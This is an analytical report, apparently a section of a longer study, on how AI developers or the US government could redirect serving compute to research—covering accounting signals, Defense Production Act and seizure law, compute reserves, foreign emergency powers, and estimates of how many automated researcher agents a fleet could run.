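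A large shift of compute to research would be easier to see in a company's accounts than a small one. Suppose Anthropic had moved a quarter of its paid serving compute to research for three months, at average first-half spending. Its cost of revenue would have fallen by about $0.3 billion, or 25%, and its R&D compute spending would have risen by the same amount, or about 10%. Few analysts would have noticed that extra 10%, because R&D compute spending had grown fivefold in a year, or about 50% a quarter. The fall in cost of revenue would have been easier to spot, but a more efficient model could also have caused it. Falling sales while customers still complained of shortages would have been a stronger sign of a shift.

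Short episodes could go unnoticed in the quarterly totals. A company growing by 47% a quarter could stop all sales for two of the 13 weeks and still report growth of about 24%. If it instead shifted a tenth of its serving fleet for two weeks, mostly from free users, the accounts might show no trace of it.

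## Could a government take over the serving fleet in an emergency?

The United States government could order AI companies to do its work before their customers' work, and it might be able to order them to use their serving chips for other purposes. No general law lets it seize data centres. Putting government work first would not alone speed up a developer's research, because the government would get the capacity. To turn the fleet over to research, officials would also have to order the research, and no court has decided whether they can.

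### Four ways to get capacity

A government can buy capacity like any other customer, or it can order a company to do government work first. It can also allocate capacity among different users and uses. The most drastic step is to seize the facilities.

| Act | Main US law | Effect on other customers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Ordinary contracts | Little, unless chips are short | Money |
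| Priority order | Defense Production Act, Title I | They wait behind the government | The company must normally sell the service |
| Allocation | Defense Production Act, Title I | The government decides what they get | Hardly any use since the Korean War |
| Seizure | A few narrow statutes | They may lose service altogether | Weak legal basis, and compensation |

Government purchases of AI have been small compared with the companies' other sales. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum value of its contract was little more than a day's revenue.

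Under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can require a company to accept a contract and perform it before any other. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company must fill orders rated DO before unrated orders, and orders rated DX before both. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, calls this power well established in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* and notes that agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services.

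A company can charge its usual price for a rated order, so the government would have to pay for the capacity. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all activities under the Defense Production Act since the 2020 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is less than Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. The Commerce Department's rules now reserve allocation for cases where priority orders can't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. A directive, one type of allocation order, can require a company to divert facilities from one purpose to another. In principle, the government could use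 a directive to make a developer stop answering customers and run experiments instead.

The President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government has no other way to meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. AI computing was short throughout 2026, so a president could plausibly make both findings.

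### The Act expires on 11 December 2026

The Defense Production Act was in force in late November 2026 but was due to expire within weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) shows that Congress had already moved the expiry date from January to 30 September 2026. The next extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved it to 11 December. The President signed that extension on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

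Congress usually renews the Act, but sometimes late. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years. The first lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and the second from October to November 2025. Government funding runs out on the same day as the current extension. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) says another short funding law is possible, perhaps lasting into January or March 2027, with narrow extensions for expiring programmes.

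During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone argues that they could still place rated orders under certain contracts that already carried a rating. An agency that expected to need AI computing could therefore protect itself by signing a rated contract with no fixed quantity while the Act was in force.

H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the Act for five years, would also let the President use Title I only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart in August. The new condition might not restrain a president much, since presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority and often do. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute,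 argues that administrations of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to justify economic intervention.

### Could an order cover research?

Cloud computing fits the Act's definitions fairly well. "Facilities" includes buildings and services relating to their use, which would cover rented space and machines in a data centre. Chips count as "materials" because they are products. "Services" includes any effort needed to develop, produce or use a critical technology item, and the President can designate technologies as critical. Access to a model would probably count as a service. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Rozenshtein thinks this makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all.

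A developer would have better arguments that it doesn't have to supply the particular thing the government wanted. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company can normally reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms, or if the company doesn't supply that item or perform that service. It can also refuse to supply something that it makes only for its own use and has filled no orders for in the past two years. A developer could use that last ground to withhold an automated researcher it had never released. But the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order despite these objections.

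The government would have the strongest case if it ordered machine time or access to a model already on sale. It could then give the model research tasks, as a paying customer could. If the developer sold a capable automated researcher, officials could get a large amount of AI research done without ordering the developer's staff to do any.

Requiring the developer to carry out a new research project would be much harder to defend. Some agencies have claimed that the Act lets them force a company to make something it doesn't ordinarily supply. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge cited by Rozenshtein, thinks Congress would have needed to state this clearly. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services expressly includes development.

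Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a judge refused the request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The Defense Production Act gives officials a firmer basis than the law the FBI used, because Congress wrote the Act to let the government direct industry. Even so, Rozenshtein thinks courts might object to forcing a company to build something at odds with its product.

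If the government directed a developer to use its serving chips for its own research, the government wouldn't be buying a product, so it would have no delivery to inspect. Officials could check that customers had lost access and that the chips were busy, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the company was working on its most promising ideas.

### How one order would work

Suppose the Pentagon wanted 100,000 H100e of OpenAI's capacity for 90 days to search military software for security flaws, using a model OpenAI already sold. OpenAI's serving fleet was close to 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so the order would take about 11% of it.

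The Pentagon would first decide that the work was necessary for national defence and that it belonged to an approved programme. It would then send OpenAI a signed order with a DO rating and a delivery date. OpenAI would normally have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, or ten for a DX order. For some emergency work, the deadline can be as short as six hours.

If OpenAI accepted, it would have to reschedule unrated customers' work as needed to deliver on time. The regulations would let it choose which of those customers to cut. It would probably start with free users, then lower the rate limits of customers without reserved capacity.

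The order might also affect OpenAI's suppliers. If OpenAI needed extra chips to fill the order, it would have to pass the rating on in its own order to a cloud company. The cloud company would then have to put OpenAI ahead of its unrated clients, unless this interfered with a rated order it had already accepted. One of those clients, such as a retailer, could lose computing capacity even if it had never bought anything from OpenAI.

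Customers who lost service would have little legal protection. The government's order would override their private contracts, and the Act exempts companies from damages for obeying such an order. This exemption is one of the few provisions that don't expire with the rest of the Act. A hospital or power company could ask the Commerce Department for help, and the department could arrange a rating for that customer's order too.

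After 90 days, the Pentagon would have its list of security flaws, and OpenAI's researchers would have had no more chips than before. They might have had fewer if OpenAI had taken some of the capacity from research to limit the effect on customers.

### Seizure and compensation

The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. Two other laws give the President narrower powers to take over facilities.

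Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act lets the President order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work. If the owner of a suitable plant, mine or other facility refuses or fails to fill the order, the President can take possession and have an agency run it. The owner is entitled to fair compensation. The section fits a data centre much less well than a munitions factory, because it covers articles and materials but does not mention services. Government lawyers would have to argue that a trained model or a set of research results is an article.

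Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President close, use or control wire communications facilities during a war or threat of war. The Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include equipment and services incidental to sending messages. That would probably cover a data centre's network links, and cutting those links would stop the centre from serving customers. But a chip running an experiment isn't sending a message, so the section probably wouldn't let the government use the chips for research.

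Without a statute, the President would have to rely on the Constitution alone. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no such power. Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's will. Congress let the requisition title expire in 1953, and a court could count that against a president who seized a data centre.

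The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The amount owed would depend on whether the government had taken only machines or a whole business. In the first half of 2026, compute for Anthropic's paying customers cost at most $0.4 billion a month, while those customers paid $2.7 billion. For property taken temporarily, courts usually award market rent but not lost profits. But in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court also required payment for the temporary loss of a laundry's customer routes, because the Army had taken over the entire business and the company couldn't serve its customers from anywhere else. A developer that lost its whole serving fleet could argue for similar compensation.

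Two older cases suggest how courts might treat everyone else. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a firm that had contracted to buy some of it received no compensation. Customers who lose access to a model would probably be in the same position. But in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), a mill won compensation after the government took water power that the mill had a right to use. A developer with a lease on particular chips could cite that case even if a cloud company owned the hardware.

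### What officials have done so far

The clearest threat against an AI developer came in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) first reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company until that Friday to drop these restrictions. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt Claude to military needs. An Associated Press report carried by PBS similarly described the second threat as a way for the military to use Anthropic's products even where the company disapproved.

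The next day, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy support for it in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The legal publication Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen the supply chain designation instead. Under the designation, Anthropic would continue to serve the military for six months.

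The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Claude, so it doesn't show that officials wanted Anthropic's serving fleet. But an official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because it needed the company's models immediately. The same need could lead it to demand more capacity in a crisis. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if a credible threat changed the company's behaviour.

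*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If officials can keep a model from most customers, they can reduce the demand for serving compute without giving any order about data centres, though restricting access is different from moving chips.

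In November, Pentagon leaders may also have discussed using the Act to press Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. An administration official told the Post that the government could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place, and it is unclear whether anyone gave Nvidia such a warning.

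### Capacity pledged in advance

A government that expects to need compute in an emergency could pay companies to promise it beforehand. The US military already does this with aircraft. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951, pledge passenger and cargo planes and their crews for use in a crisis. In return, they can compete for the military's ordinary transport business.

The military can call up the planes in three stages, from a regional crisis to national mobilisation. Airlines must have them ready within 24 hours in the first two stages and 48 hours in the third. The airlines continue to operate the planes. The military has activated the fleet for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation from Afghanistan. For the evacuation in August 2021, it called up only 18 planes from six airlines. They carried people onward from safer airports so that military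 aircraft could concentrate on flights out of Kabul.

A compute reserve could work in similar stages. In a small crisis, it might draw on chips that were idle or serving free users, while in a larger one it would take capacity from paying customers. If the five large American developers in Epoch AI's estimates had each pledged a tenth of their compute at the end of 2025, the reserve would have held about 610,000 H100e, or roughly half of Anthropic's fleet. Developers could write possible interruptions into customers' contracts and rehearse the switch every year.

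The Defense Production Act offers a way to organise such a reserve. It allows companies to make voluntary agreements with the government and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The military's reserve shipping programme already uses this provision. In June 2026, President Trump invoked the same provision to address munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

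An airliner does much the same job for the military as for an airline, but AI research for the government could require secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and a model the developer had never shown to outsiders. If companies pledged only chips, they and the government would have to negotiate all of this during the crisis.

### Powers in China, Britain and the EU

China's National Defence Mobilization Law, passed in 2010, is broader than anything in force in the United States. Once China's top legislative body decides to mobilise, the state can requisition civilian equipment and facilities if its reserves can't meet the need in time. Organisations and individuals must comply, and the state must return what it can and pay compensation. The law also allows the government to call up most men aged 18 to 60 and most women aged 18 to 55 for defence support work, so it could order engineers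 to run the chips it requisitioned.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security, and existing laws must be inadequate. Regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Using the computers for a week would fit these limits better than a long research programme would. Ministers could requisition only machines in the United Kingdom. No government had used these powers when ministers reviewed the Act in 2022.

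The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, is much weaker. When a crisis causes severe shortages, the European Commission can ask companies to prioritize important goods or services. A company can decline if it explains why. If it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts. National governments remain responsible for security, so a compulsory order to an AI company would more likely come from one of them.

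### Staff, weights and foreign sites

Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the government can't use it to make a developer's engineers stay in their jobs. An agency that seized a data centre would need people who understood its network, software and faults. Finding them would be especially difficult at Anthropic, which uses several makes of chip. The government would probably have to leave the existing staff in charge and hope that few resigned.

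A government that controlled the machines also might not control the model. A developer may encrypt its weights or keep its best model at only a few sites. If the government demanded a copy, the developer could argue that it had never supplied weights to anyone and that they were trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets. The government might get the weights, but perhaps only after paying a great deal. Without them, it could run an openly available model on the chips, probably with worse results.

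Ratings have no legal force on suppliers outside the United States. The government has arrangements with several allies under which foreign companies can volunteer to put American defence orders first. An order to an American developer could still affect its chips abroad if the company chose to use them for the government's work instead of taking capacity from its domestic customers. The host country might object or claim the machines for itself.

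A lawsuit could delay an order, though perhaps not for long. Refusing to obey can bring criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it could get within days. The steel companies in *Youngstown* won an injunction three weeks after Truman's order, and the Supreme Court ruled about five weeks later. A developer can load a model onto new servers within hours, so the government could complete weeks of research before the courts stopped it. A lawsuit would matter more if the government needed the chips for a year.

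### Concentrating compute in *AI 2027*

A government can also combine several companies' fleets, which no single developer could do. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the United States doing this in one of its two endings. The leading developer, the fictional company OpenBrain, slows down to make its AI safer. To keep OpenBrain ahead of China, the President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the most advanced AI projects at five rival American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

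The Act would not clearly allow such a sale. The President could give OpenBrain's orders to cloud companies a priority rating, which would put OpenBrain ahead of its rivals for rented chips. He could also try to use directives to stop the rivals' projects, but this would stretch a power that presidents have hardly used for 70 years. Forcing companies to hand over ownership of their chips looks much more like requisition, the power Congress let expire in 1953. The transfer would be far easier if the rivals agreed to it, perhaps under pressure, or if Congress passed a new law allowing it.

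AI compute is also more concentrated in the scenario than it was at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, the five largest American developers together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at that time, so merging their fleets would not have given one company a 50% share. To reach that share, the government would also have needed chips from cloud companies' other clients or from services such as search and advertising.

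Even so, a merger would have given one developer far more capacity than dropping its own customers could. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five fleets totaled about 6.1 million H100e, and OpenAI used about 0.87 million of that for R&D. Giving OpenAI all five fleets and ending all customer service would have multiplied its R&D compute by seven, while dropping only its own customers would have doubled it. Research across the five companies would have grown by much less, because the other four would have had to stop their own research.

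## How many automated researchers could the fleet run?

The chips serving OpenAI's customers in 2026 could probably run between 400,000 and a million copies of a leading model at once as agents, which take many steps towards a goal and use software tools along the way. Anthropic's could probably run a few hundred thousand. Both estimates are rough, because the same chips can run many more copies if the model is smaller or each copy runs more slowly. The number of copies also isn't equivalent to a number of human researchers, because each copy does less than a person in some ways and more in others.

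### Counting by arithmetic

The simplest method divides the operations a fleet can perform per second by the operations a model needs to produce one token. This gives tokens per second, which must then be converted into a number of workers.

Epoch AI used this method in 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, its leading model at the time. It assumed that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for inference and ran them at 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, which comes to around 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the fleet could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for business customers brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined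 the two estimates to get 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first was based on the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. This would make the fleet equal to 80 million workers. The second was based on the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour, which ranged from 100,000 to 1 million according to METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the fleet equals 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

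Other researchers have divided a fleet's operations per second by those of a human brain. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the same fleet would equal only about 100,000 workers. Even with the same assumptions about the chips, the estimate therefore varies by a factor of 800, from 100,000 to 80 million, depending on what counts as one worker.

Estimating the number of agents from arithmetic alone also goes wrong because agents do a lot of rereading. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, more than 85% of the tokens agents used came from prompts the model had already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. The KV cache lets the chips skip most of the arithmetic for those tokens. If an agent uses a million tokens and 85% are cached, only 150,000 need full processing.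 Counting all million as fully processed would underestimate the number of agents by a factor of almost seven, if arithmetic were the only limit. But the cache takes up memory, which often runs out first.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that includes memory and the links between chips. It estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 can handle as many requests at once as eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index. The GB300's lead in plain arithmetic is much smaller. If it counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the similar GB200, then 400 GB300s have the same H100e count as 1,000 H200s but can run more than three times as many agents.

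If a developer serves customers on its older chips and keeps the newest for research, the older chips would run far fewer agents than their share of the fleet's H100e implies. Agent capacity can also grow faster than computing capacity. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that worldwide agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here, partly because the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should raise capacity per chip by a factor of about 2.2 instead of eight.

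### Counting by memory, and the price of speed

The memory method asks how many copies fit on a chip and how fast the chip can read what each one needs. To write one token for every copy, the chip reads the model's weights once and each copy's cache once. If W is the size of the weights, K the size of one copy's cache, n the number of copies sharing the weights and B the memory bandwidth, each copy's speed is

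v = B / (W + nK)

The number of copies can rise until the caches fill the memory that the weights leave free.

In an example for the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean imagined a model with 10 trillion weights running on a large inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. He expected a leading developer to design such a chip for itself by 2027. At half a byte each, the weights take up 5 terabytes. Setting aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes leaves 11 for the caches, and Dean calculated that this would hold 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. The chip reads all 16 terabytes of weights and caches to generate one token for every copy, so each copy generates 720 / 16 = 45 tokens per second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies.

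The estimate of 440 copies depends heavily on the size of the cache. It assumes 25 gigabytes per copy, but a model of the shape Dean describes, with 250 layers that are each 50,000 numbers wide, would need about 250 gigabytes to store everything at half a byte per number, so only 44 copies would fit. Developers do use methods that shrink the cache about tenfold, which makes Dean's figure possible, though he doesn't mention one. Context length matters just as much. With the 262,000 tokens that Li's index assumes, only about 33 copies would fit even with the compressed cache.

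The same chips can also run fewer copies much faster. A developer can spread one set of weights over several chips, which read the weights in parallel, and let fewer copies share them. The table applies the formula to a thousand of Dean's chips. The top and bottom rows are his own examples, and the middle row scales down his forecast of 300,000 copies on 4,000 chips in early 2027.

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
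|---|---|---|---|
| 440 copies on each chip | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 300 copies on each group of four chips | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| 10 copies on each group of ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

Moving from the top row to the middle one makes each copy five times faster and reduces total output by only an eighth. But in the bottom row, the chips spend about 95% of their time reading weights for just ten copies, so total output falls by more than 90%. These figures assume that the links between chips are fast enough not to cause delays.

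Even the slowest arrangement is faster than a human. Epoch AI's figure for human thought, 240,000 tokens in eight hours, is about 8 tokens per second, so a copy running at 45 tokens per second is more than five times as fast, and one running at 230 is nearly 30 times as fast. It is therefore accurate to describe the same fleet as either 440,000 researchers or 1,000 extremely fast ones.

Real systems may fall well short of such calculations. When Epoch AI compared its index with measurements on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput, according to the Russian report. Direct tests avoid some of this uncertainty. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many a system can serve at once while meeting speed targets. The sessions include pauses for running code, with a median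 of one second, and contexts averaging about 27,000 tokens. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at one of these targets. That is a seller's best case, and it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's factor of eight, which is per chip rather than per megawatt.

### Epoch AI's worldwide count

Epoch AI published a much larger count on 2 October 2026. It estimated that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best available models.

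In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in most AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many GB300s, or chips of equal capacity, the projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 could supply. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each GB300 could run, based on tests of how chips serve models and on the cost of an hour of an agent's time. They count one agent for each session that runs without a break, on a model similar to the ones that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use.

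An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, a little over four times a full-time employee's 40. Li and Bye therefore equate their range to the working hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. This comparison counts only hours, not the agents' higher speed or the uneven quality of their work.

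The same hardware could run far more agents with a model that needs less compute. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, it could run about 1.9 billion, 11 to 58 times as many. The number also depends on the type of request. In another estimate, Epoch AI calculated that all the world's Blackwell chips could generate around 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, which uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. That would be enough for 440 million simultaneous streams at 45 tokens per second. But Epoch AI assumed requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and an agent in the middle of a research task usually has far more to keep in memory.

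One developer could run fewer agents than the worldwide range. The chips have to reach data centres and start working, and Epoch AI cautions that its shipment data include some chips that may never be used. The range is also based on using all the new memory for agents, but developers need a good part of it for training, and other companies own much of the rest.

OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 11% of the world total, which had just passed 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If OpenAI kept that share through 2027 and used half of it to serve customers, its serving fleet could run about 1.8 to 9.4 million frontier agents. Anthropic had about 8% of the world's compute. If it also kept its share and used a third of it to serve customers, its serving fleet could run 0.9 to 4.6 million. Both estimates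 are for fleets that will not be fully installed before 2028.

### Counting by cost

The number of agents a developer could run in 2026 can be estimated from its compute budget, without knowing which chips it has. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that serves customers, but if the even split of 2025 continued, it would be $25 billion, or about $2.9 million an hour. That would pay for about 285,000 agents running at once if each cost $10 an hour, or about 2.85 million at $1 an hour.

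Those two prices match Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that GPT-5 could do an hour of human work for $1 to $10. But an agent may finish that work in minutes, so the estimate isn't quite the price of an agent-hour.

Li and Bye's revenue estimate allows a more recent calculation. They estimate that if a fifth of the new compute earned money at current API prices (what businesses pay per token), annual revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. A fifth of the agents in their estimate is 6.6 to 34 million. If the lower revenue goes with the lower number of agents and the higher with the higher, each agent brings in about $45 an hour at the low end and $18 at the high end.

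Customers pay those prices, but a developer running its own agents pays only for the compute. Anthropic spent about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, an agent-hour priced at $18 to $45 would cost about $2.70 to $6.80 in compute.

| Cost per agent-hour | Basis | Agents for $2.9 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | API price, lower end of Li and Bye's agent count | 63,000 |
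| $18 | API price, upper end of the count | 160,000 |
| $6.80 | Compute cost, lower end | 420,000 |
| $2.70 | Compute cost, upper end | 1.06 million |

The bottom two rows are the better guide to what a reallocation could achieve, since the developer would already be paying for the chips. They could still be off by a factor of two or more. OpenAI may earn less per dollar of compute than Anthropic, so each agent would cost it more and it could run fewer. Anthropic's ratio also averages over subscriptions and business customers, who may use the models quite differently from a research agent.

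These counts are lower than the 1.8 to 9.4 million in Epoch AI's study, mainly because the study counts the far larger fleet OpenAI will have once all chips shipped through 2027 are running. If OpenAI's spending tripled again in 2027, as it has each year recently, the same costs per agent-hour would give about 1.3 to 3.2 million agents, which overlaps with the lower part of the study's range.

### Why researchers can multiply faster than compute

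A developer that turns its serving fleet over to automated researchers starts from the number it already runs. If running them takes a share a of its compute and customers take a share s, the switch multiplies the number of researchers by

(a + s) / a

Dean forecast that a leading developer in 2026 would use 4% of its compute to run automated researchers and 28% to serve customers. Moving all the customer-serving compute to automated researchers would let the developer run (4 + 28) / 4, or eight, times as many. Total R&D compute would grow by only 39%.

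The smaller a is, the larger the multiplier, so a very large multiplier can just mean that a company has run few researchers so far. Dean's shares for 2024 were 1% and 33%, which would have meant a 34-fold increase. He expected 6% and 13% by the end of 2027, which would mean about a threefold increase. The multiplier also holds only if the extra researchers use the same model at the same speed as the existing ones, on chips that suit them equally well.

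In September 2026, Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform, a figure that can be used to estimate *a*. At $2.70 to $6.80 per agent-hour, they would cost $81,000 to $204,000 an hour. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $4.5 million an hour, so these agents would account for 1.8% to 4.5% of that spending. Dean's guess of 4% falls within this range.

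If a third of Anthropic's compute served customers, giving that third to agents like these would increase their number 8 to 19 times, from 30,000 to between about 250,000 and 580,000. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 30,000 were probably working on products instead of research, and others may have been waiting for a tool or a person to respond, which uses much less compute than writing tokens. Anthropic may also have been running agents outside its main platform.

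The multiplier could also shrink quickly if internal use of agents keeps doubling about every month, as Epoch AI found for OpenAI's researchers. Suppose agents used 1% of a developer's compute and customers used half. Giving the customers' share to agents would let the developer run 51 times as many. After three more months of doubling, agents would use 8%, and the same switch would let it run only about seven times as many, though the total number of agents would be similar in both cases.

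### Why a copy is not a full researcher

A copy may be unable to do some of a researcher's tasks. Epoch AI cautioned in 2025 that its 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because people could do many tasks that AI systems could not, however much inference compute the systems used. Reliability also matters, because a research project has many steps and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time.

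How much failures reduce the effective workforce depends on whether anyone can tell good results from bad. If an automatic test catches every failure, the developer can run the project again, and 400,000 agents with a 36% success rate do the work of about 143,000 that never fail. Code speedups are easy to test this way. There may be no such test for a claim about why a training method works, and a wrong answer that looks right could mislead other agents.

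People can check results too, but few are available to do it. If each of 400,000 agents produced one result a day and a person needed five minutes to review it, the reviews would take about 33,000 hours a day, or the full working day of more than 4,000 people. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the leading developers together had on the order of 10,000 employees, many of whom were not researchers. Agents could review one another's work, but this would use some of the fleet, and copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors.

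Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 equally promising experiments and each copy picks one at random. A thousand copies would cover about 632 of them, because some copies would pick the same experiment. Eight thousand copies would cover nearly all 1,000, so eight times as many researchers would test only 58% more ideas. A shared list of assignments would prevent the duplication, but 7,000 of the 8,000 copies would then need other work. Without such a list, real copies would probably cover fewer experiments than random choice would, because they would favour the same few.

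In other respects, a copy can do more than one person. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world's chips could support 6.8 million digital employees, but that these could write as much code and text as 68 to 680 million people. The advantage disappears when an agent has to click through ordinary desktop software. On a test of such tasks, the best agent at the time succeeded about as often as people did, and research on the same kind of task found that agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. AI researchers mostly work with code and command lines, where agents are much faster, but they also wait for experiments to finish. If an experiment takes six hours to run, an agent that writes it in two minutes gets the result only 58 minutes sooner than a person who writes it in an hour.

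## What could the fleet achieve by reasoning much longer on hard problems?

The chips serving OpenAI's customers could probably support 40 to 100 efforts at once, each as large as the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Those efforts are much less likely to solve 40 to 100 comparable problems. On a fixed set of hard problems, each new solution tends to take more compute than the last, and recent results suggest that using a better model can achieve more than using much more compute. Long reasoning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, and these make up only part of AI research.

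### Three ways to use more inference

A developer can let a model reason longer before it answers, so it can try several approaches and check its steps. The Decoder reported in 2025 that, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, the company's first reasoning model, o1, worked on a question for seconds, while a new experimental model could work for hours. Adding chips speeds up a single line of reasoning only to a point, because the model must write each token before the next.

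Another option is to make many attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. Even a second attempt can help. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs, and eight across both.

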